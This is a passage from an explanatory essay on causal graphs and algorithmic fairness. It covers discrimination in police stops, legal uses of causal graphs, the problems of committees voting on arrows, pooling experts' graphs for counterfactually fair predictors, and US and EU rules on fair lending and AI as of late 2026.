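Officers use force more readily against Black people in both kinds of stop, and against more than twice as many of them overall. But a smaller share of Black people's stops involve force, because so many of those stops are for minor behaviour. An analyst with only the combined records would conclude that officers favour Black people.

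Knox and colleagues show that without strong assumptions, researchers can't determine the true effect of race from the records, even among people the police stopped. They derive bounds on the effect, which require an outside estimate of how many stops would not have happened if the person had been white. In the example, that number is 380 of the 500 Black people. When they reanalysed published findings on the use of force, they found that the usual method could greatly underestimate discrimination or miss it altogether.

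Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) reply in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that researchers can still estimate discrimination in the later decision. Write Y(a) for whether an officer would use force if the person's race were a. The condition they need is

Y(a) is independent of A, given the recorded details X, among people the police stopped.

This is the ignorability assumption again, but it covers only people who reached the second decision, and compares only those with the same recorded details. If the records in the example distinguish serious stops from minor ones, an analyst can compare like with like. The gap is 10 percentage points in serious stops and 5 in minor ones. Averaged over the stops of Black people, that is

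(100 × 10 + 400 × 5) / 500 = 6 points.

This correctly measures how much less often officers would have used force on the same people, once stopped, if they had been white. It leaves out that most of them wouldn't have been stopped. Officers used force on 90 of the 500 Black people and would have used it on 41 of them had they been white, so the full effect, including the difference in stops, is 49 people, or 9.8 points.

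The two groups of researchers therefore disagree partly about which question to ask. When they ask the same question, they disagree mainly about whether the records contain everything that matters. Gaebler and colleagues apply their method to prosecutors' charging decisions, where complete records are more plausible because prosecutors work largely from written files that a researcher can also examine. That assumption is harder to accept for police stops, because the officer who made the stop also recorded the reason for it, so the recorded reason may itself be a tainted variable.

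### What the law asks of a graph

Binkytė, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, describe how courts, mainly in the European Union, could use causal graphs explicitly when someone challenges an algorithm. In law, they explain, causation is a question of fact, which the parties must establish with accurate or at least plausible evidence. The procedure must also be fair, so neither party should have an advantage in obtaining the facts it needs.

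They suggest that experts build the graph in steps:

1. Run a causal discovery algorithm, such as PC, on the data.
2. Add or remove arrows using knowledge of the field.
3. Classify each mediator as an "explaining" variable, whose influence is justified, or a "proxy", whose influence isn't.
4. Choose a measure of discrimination that fits the graph, and estimate it.

This would have made the Harvard dispute easier to follow, but Card and Arcidiacono would still have disagreed at the second step. The third step is also partly a legal question. An economist can estimate how much of a pay gap runs through rank, but the law helps determine whether an employer may rely on rank. Binkytė and colleagues treat the direct effect of a protected attribute as never justifiable, yet American courts let colleges use race directly, within limits, until 2023.

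Equal access to evidence is harder to achieve when a company keeps its system secret. Binkytė and colleagues cite cases in which people wanted to examine such systems, and say that courts relied instead on general expert opinion about how well the systems worked. This fairly describes *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider COMPAS scores although the company wouldn't disclose how it calculated them. It is wrong about *State v. Pickett* (2021), in which a New Jersey court ordered access for the defence to the source code of DNA-matching software, despite evidence that a full examination could take eight and a half years. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), which they also cite, Canada's Supreme Court ruled against the prison service because it hadn't checked whether its risk assessments were accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

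A court also has to rule for one side, while an auditor can report that discrimination is undetermined. When two causal graphs explain the evidence equally well, the party with the burden of proof loses. Courts have decided who carries that burden and whose discrimination an institution must answer for. They have relied on experts to say which variables influence which, and have treated the choice between experts as a finding of fact about one institution. Another judge could hear the same arguments about a different college's personal rating, find that race did influence it, and leave the rating out of the regression without contradicting the Harvard rulings.

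## Who should decide which graph an institution adopts?

A judge usually considers a disputed arrow in a causal graph only after someone has sued. By then the institution may have relied on a graph for years, even if nobody drew it, because choosing a fair predictor's inputs involves assumptions about what race or sex affects. Someone has to choose the graph earlier, and several parties could do so.

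| Decider | What it knows | What it gains from a given graph | Who can overrule it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modelling team | The data, and how the predictor uses each variable | Fewer arrows out of the protected attribute mean more usable inputs and better accuracy | Managers |
| Internal risk function | The law, past complaints, the firm's other models | A graph that is easy to defend | Senior managers, regulators |
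| Outside auditor | Methods, and how other institutions treat the same variables | A client who passes may come back | The client, by hiring someone else |
| Regulator | Practice across an industry, but less about each firm | A rule it can enforce and the government supports | Courts, legislators, later appointees |
| Court | Whatever evidence the two sides produce | Very little | Higher courts, legislators |
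| People affected | How they came to have their grades, jobs and addresses | Better predictions for themselves or their group | Usually all of the above |

The modelling team often decides by default, because it picks the inputs. If its managers reward accuracy, the team has the same reason to deny a disputed arrow that Ana and Ben's employer has.

Risk departments and outside auditors are less involved with the predictor, but the institution still pays them. A regulator could prescribe one graph for a whole industry. That would stop firms from picking graphs that suit them, but any mistake in it would affect every applicant. A court has the least to gain, but it decides about one institution at a time and hears only the evidence the parties bring.

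The people affected know things that no dataset records, such as why they took a job or avoided a department. But they don't all want the same graph. With the cutoff at 1.0, Ana gets hired under Graph 1 and Ben under Graph 2. A panel of applicants could disagree about the graph just as a panel of statisticians could, and the applicants would also have their own jobs at stake.

### Passing your own audit

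An institution that draws its own graph can make its predictor pass a fairness test by leaving out one arrow. Ana and Ben's employer could make E + 0.25 pass by denying the arrow from A to the score, without changing any hiring decisions. Kareem and Çeliktaş found the same effect in their loan simulation, where leaving out one arrow cut the share of decisions that counted as discriminatory from 0.430 to 0.012.

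One proposal, causal evidentiary governance, would require the institution to publish its graph before using the predictor, with each path marked as permitted or forbidden. Every decision would then produce a signed record containing the applicant's data, the prediction, the contribution of each path, and a digital fingerprint of the graph (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file). The records would go into a Merkle tree, a data structure that lets an auditor detect tampering by checking a few codes instead of the whole archive. A lender could then no longer redraw the graph after a complaint to justify its decision.

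This proves which graph the lender used, but not that the graph is right. If the lender leaves out the arrow on the first day, every signed record will point to the wrong graph and the audit will still pass.

Kareem and Çeliktaş tried to get the graph right by asking two experts to work independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts' agreement was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are permitted. The researchers settled the differences using guidance from supervisors and the work of Plečko and Bareinboim. But two experts with similar training can agree and both be wrong, and no borrowers took part in the process.

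A lender can also clear a predictor by how it labels the paths. In another version of the simulation, gender affects debt and credit score, and the lender has marked these paths as permitted. The measure is then exactly zero, although the classifier approves 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women. Counting every path as forbidden raises it to 6%, just above the 5% limit that Kareem and Çeliktaş use. (The approval rates are identical to those in the dataset that supposedly has no gender effect, so the simulation may not contain quite what its label promises.)

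It would help if an institution changed the default, so that it let anyone add an arrow out of the protected attribute and required evidence to remove it. However, a few careless or hostile additions could then leave the predictor with no inputs.

### Voting on arrows

If a committee votes on each arrow separately, it can adopt a graph with a cycle even when no member's graph has one. Suppose three modellers are discussing whether students have jobs (X), how much they study (Y) and their grades (Z). The first thinks that jobs reduce study and that studying less lowers grades (X → Y → Z). The second thinks that study improves grades and that good grades bring scholarships, so those students don't need jobs (Y → Z → X). The third thinks that grades affect who needs a job and that jobs reduce study (Z → X → Y). Each arrow gets two of the three votes, so the committee adopts the cycle X → Y →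 Z → X.

| Modeller | X → Y | Y → Z | Z → X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First: X → Y → Z | yes | yes | no |
| Second: Y → Z → X | no | yes | yes |
| Third: Z → X → Y | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each arrow wins by two votes to one, and together the arrows form a loop. Nobody on the committee believes in a loop. The committee also can't use one, because working out a person's counterfactual means going through the variables in causal order, and a loop has no such order.

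Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, give a similar example in which three experts advise an aid agency about crop yields, famine and political conflict. They also prove that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. If there are at least three variables, no rule for combining graphs meets all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of loop-free graphs.
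- It always produces a loop-free graph.
- It is unbiased: it decides each arrow using only the votes on that arrow, and it doesn't favour "there is an arrow" over "there isn't" or the reverse.
- It doesn't simply copy the graph of one fixed person.

The result is related to Arrow's theorem, which shows that rules for combining people's rankings of candidates face a similar conflict.

Averaging the experts' probabilities instead of voting on their arrows causes a different problem. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability are independent. One gives each event a probability of 20%, and the other gives each 60%. Their average probability for both happening is (4% + 36%)/2 = 20%. But if the events were independent and each had the average probability of 40%, the figure would be 16%. The averaged forecast therefore contains a correlation that neither expert believes in.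 In a fairness dispute, averaging could create a correlation between race and an input in the same way.

### Ways round the theorem

Each way round the theorem gives up one of the conditions, and some of them affect who benefits.

A vote can't produce a loop if everyone accepts that causes come before effects and agrees when each variable happened. Agreeing on a time order often works in fairness disputes. The committee on student jobs could consider jobs in autumn, study in winter and grades in spring. A time order doesn't help Ana and Ben, who already agree on it and dispute only one arrow. A vote on that arrow would give a clear answer, but the majority could be wrong.

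**Relying on a left-right pattern.** If a committee's members can be lined up so that, for every arrow, all its supporters are on one side of all its opponents, and the number of members is odd, then majority voting on each arrow gives the middle member's graph. A committee might fit this pattern if people's causal graphs follow their politics, as Lam suggests. But then whoever appoints the members can choose the graph by choosing who is in the middle.

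A committee can prevent loops by accepting an arrow only if a large majority votes for it. With m variables, a share above (m − 1)/m is enough. Fewer than 1/m of the members then reject each accepted arrow. A loop has at most m arrows, so the members who reject any of its arrows make up less than the whole committee. At least one member must therefore have voted for the entire loop, which is impossible because every member's own graph is loop-free.

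With ten variables and 20 members, an arrow would need 19 votes. That rule strongly favours leaving arrows out, and missing arrows are the grounds for judging a predictor fair. Even if 18 members believed that race affects a test score, the adopted graph would omit that arrow. If everyone agrees that nothing affects the protected attribute, arrows out of it can't be part of a loop. The committee could then include each of those arrows on a single vote and keep the high threshold for the rest, which would partly fix the problem.

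The committee can **vote on the arrows in a fixed order**, one at a time, and skip any arrow that would complete a loop. This gives the chair a lot of power. Suppose race affects only whether students have jobs, and the committee wants inputs that race doesn't affect.

| Arrows the committee votes on first | Resulting graph | Safe inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X → Y and Y → Z | job → study → grades | None |
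| Y → Z and Z → X | study → grades → job | Study and grades |
| Z → X and X → Y | grades → job → study | Grades |

The members and their votes are the same in each row. A chair who wants to keep study hours in the predictor only has to put the right two arrows first. Bradley and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation.

The committee could choose the loop-free graph that disagrees with the members' graphs on as few arrows as possible. Here that gives a three-way tie that somebody has to break, because each modeller's graph has a total of four disagreements with the other two.

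One option is to trust one expert to draw the arrows, while the others help estimate how strong they are. Bradley and colleagues think this is sometimes an acceptable compromise. The remaining option, allowing loops in the graph, would rule out the standard methods for building fair predictors.

### When the votes miss the point

Voting on arrows can also overrule something that everyone believes. Suppose three modellers agree that race affects test scores, but one thinks it works through schools, another through family income and the third through neighbourhood. Each arrow gets one vote out of three and loses. The committee's graph then has no path from race to the score, so the school may use the raw score, which every member thinks is unfair. Bradley and colleagues raise the general problem, in which everyone agrees that one variable affects another but not how, and they don't offer a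 solution.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If one member accepts race → school → score, another accepts only the first arrow, and the third accepts only the second, both arrows get a majority. The score is then a descendant of race in the adopted graph, although only one member thinks it is.

To choose inputs, the committee could vote on whether each variable is a descendant of race. This can't produce a loop, because any set of answers matches a graph with an arrow straight from race to each variable voted a descendant. In the first example, the committee would vote unanimously that the score is a descendant. But the resulting graph may include a direct arrow that nobody believes in, and a predictor that adjusts the score also requires an estimate of how large the effect is.

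### Pooling graphs and keeping the predictor fair

*Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) combines voting with the rule that a fair predictor may use non-descendants of the protected attribute. In its example, a computer science department asks two professors, Alice and Bob, for causal graphs to help predict which PhD applicants to admit.

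Both professors think that gender affects job experience, that an applicant's previous department affects their final mark, and that the prediction should depend on job experience, department, mark and cover letter. Alice also thinks gender affects which department people choose. Bob doesn't, but he would use age as an input and Alice wouldn't. The head of department decides that gender is the protected attribute and that the graph will include an arrow only if both professors vote for it.

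There are two ways to proceed:

- **Removal, then pooling.** Delete every variable that either professor considers a descendant of gender, then vote on what is left. Alice's graph removes job experience, department and mark. Age and the cover letter remain, but only Bob would use age, so the predictor uses only the cover letter.
- **Pooling, then removal.** Vote on the arrows first, then delete the descendants of gender in the combined graph. The arrow from gender to department loses because Bob rejects it. Only job experience goes, and the predictor uses department, mark and cover letter.

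The first method gives each professor a veto over inputs. Like Zuo and colleagues' strict rule, it makes the predictor fair under every expert's graph but may leave almost nothing to predict from. Relying on the cover letter is also odd if anyone suspects that readers judge men's and women's letters differently.

With two experts, the second method gives each of them a veto over arrows out of gender. Zennaro and Ivanovska describe both methods as guaranteeing counterfactual fairness, but the second guarantees it only under the combined graph. In Alice's graph, department and mark are descendants of gender, so she would call the predictor unfair. The method can also let the predictor use a variable that every expert thinks gender affects, if they disagree about the causal path.

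(The printed algorithms add an arrow if it wins the vote or creates no loop. The condition has to be "and", as the text implies, or the algorithms would accept arrows that lost.)

A follow-up, Zennaro and Ivanovska's *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018), adds equations and uses the second method to score two applicants who differ only in gender. It averages each professor's score over the variables the method removed.

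| | Woman, before | Man, before | Both, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's model | 4.720 | 2.720 | 3.022 |
| Bob's model | 3.340 | 2.840 | 2.312 |

The department can then average 3.022 and 2.312 and give both applicants 2.667. (Alice's printed equations would give the woman 3.220. The published figures fit a gender effect of 2, where the equation has ½.)

The equal scores are a weak test, because the two applicants have the same department and mark. In Alice's equations, all women come from the computer science department and 30% of men come from somewhere else. If the woman had been a man, she might have had a different department and mark, and so a different score. The example shows that the method removes the influence of gender through job experience, which both professors accepted, but it doesn't test the arrow they disagreed about.

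### Facts for experts, values for the people affected?

There is a good case for letting experts decide which arrows exist and letting the people affected decide which paths to permit. Whether race affects study hours doesn't depend on how many people think so, and some people are better than others at judging the evidence. But a statistician has no special authority on whether a university should make allowances for the effect. Graphs 1 and 3 have the same arrows, so a statistician can't choose between them by working out which arrows exist.

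The division is less clear in practice, because the people affected also have evidence about the arrows. The lender that recorded job type and disability couldn't tell from its data whether heavy work disables people or disability limits which jobs they can get, but disabled applicants could often say which came first. Experts, meanwhile, make value judgements when they decide what "race" means or, as with Jamal and the three Gregs, what should change along with it. People also often permit a path because of a factual belief. Someone who accepts the path through department choice at Berkeley may change their mind if they learn that schools steered women away from science.

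An institution may also have to choose a graph without enough evidence to settle the dispute. Suppose experts can say only that A accounts for between 0.2 and 0.8 of the one-point gap in test scores. If the employer uses E + 0.25, it risks wronging people like Ana, and if it uses the Graph 1 predictor, it risks wronging people like Ben. Which error is worse is a value judgement, even though the dispute is about a fact. If the modelling team makes this choice because the question looks technical, it takes the decision away from the people who bear the risk.

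A more workable arrangement would let anyone propose variables and arrows. Experts would judge the evidence for each arrow and say where it is inconclusive. A panel that includes people from both groups would then decide which paths to permit and how to treat the unsettled arrows. The panel should decide before anyone calculates which applicants gain, because otherwise Ana and Ben will each be more convinced by the graph that favors them.

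There is very little evidence about how well involving the people affected would work. *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning* calls for more stakeholder involvement but doesn't test it. The graphs in causal fairness research mostly come from researchers, earlier papers, algorithms or one or two experts, so they can't show whether borrowers or patients would draw different arrows or accept the resulting predictor. A useful study would have applicants, staff and outside experts separately draw graphs of the same variables, build a predictor from each group's graph, and count the decisions that differ. Until somebody does this, the argument for involving the people affected rests on fairness and on what they are likely to know, not on evidence that it produces better graphs.

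### What the law required in late 2026

The EU's AI Act and the main US regulation on fair lending don't require an institution to draw a causal graph, but both affect which arrows it has a reason to care about.

The AI Act treats certain uses of AI in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement as high-risk. Kareem and Çeliktaş note that the duties for these systems include conformity assessment, technical documentation and human oversight. They present their graph as a way to help meet those duties, and don't suggest that the Act requires one.

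Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

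Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists an amendment that widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This matters for measuring fairness because an auditor who wants to switch people's protected attribute must first know or estimate it, and privacy law can make that difficult.

In the United States, federal lending rules moved the other way. The law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (harming a group through a neutral-looking policy that has no legitimate business justification). On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule that removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. The test had been in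 the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the consumer advocacy group NCLC. The rule's effective date was 21 July, and it keeps the ban on disparate treatment, according to the accounting firm KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*.

In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

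In a causal graph, disparate treatment corresponds roughly to the direct arrow from race to the decision, while disparate impact can also cover paths through credit scores or addresses. Federal lending regulators therefore now have much less reason to ask whether race affects a credit score, although whether it does still determines if a predictor that uses the score is counterfactually fair.

This may not last. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued the CFPB in federal court (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing them). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The CFPB also reversed a test that had stood for almost 50 years under the same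 statute, so its choice of graph might not outlast the next change of government.

States can still have their own rules. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the lenders' argument that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices, which federal law bars. If A is race, the Graph 1 predictor, 0.75 + (E − A), is such a choice, because it gives different predictions to two people with the same score but different races. A lender that accepts the arrow from race to a credit score could instead drop the score, which would avoid that objection but make its predictions less accurate.

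### Keeping a record of the choice

No matter who chooses the graph, other people can check the choice only if the institution writes it down. A record for Ana and Ben's employer might look like this. The panel and its reasons are invented, and the numbers come from the constructed example.

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Candidate graphs | Graphs 1, 2 and 3, and who proposed each |
| Choice | Graph 2, with the predictor E + 0.25 |
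| Reasons | Most of the panel thought that a hidden common cause explains the gap in scores. Nobody had experimental evidence |
| Permitted paths | None. The direct effect of A on ratings is unfair |
| Dissent | Two members think that A causes at least 0.6 of the one-point gap, which would tie Ana with Ben or put her ahead |
| Sensitivity | If Graph 1 is right, the violation is 1, and 37% of decisions would change with the applicant's group. The Graph 1 predictor would decide differently for 19% of applicants |
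| Who decided | Names, roles, and who can overrule them |
| Review | In 12 months, or sooner if a study finds that A causes more than half of the gap |

The employer's recorded reasons should state whether it relied on Graph 2 or Graph 3, since the predictor doesn't show which. Otherwise, an employer could adopt the predictor on factual grounds and switch to a moral defence once the evidence went against those grounds.

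The review threshold is one half because the Graph 1 predictor has the smaller violation once A causes more than half of the gap. Fixing the threshold in advance makes it harder for the employer to dismiss an inconvenient study. Kareem and Çeliktaş suggest mandatory periodic reviews of the graph. Their digital fingerprinting of the record would show whether anyone had edited it between reviews.

The dissent and sensitivity entries are the most useful to an outsider, but they are also the ones an institution has most reason to leave out. If the record shows that two panel members predicted the problem, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it against the institution. Institutions are therefore unlikely to keep full records unless a regulator requires them or courts treat an honest record as evidence of good faith.
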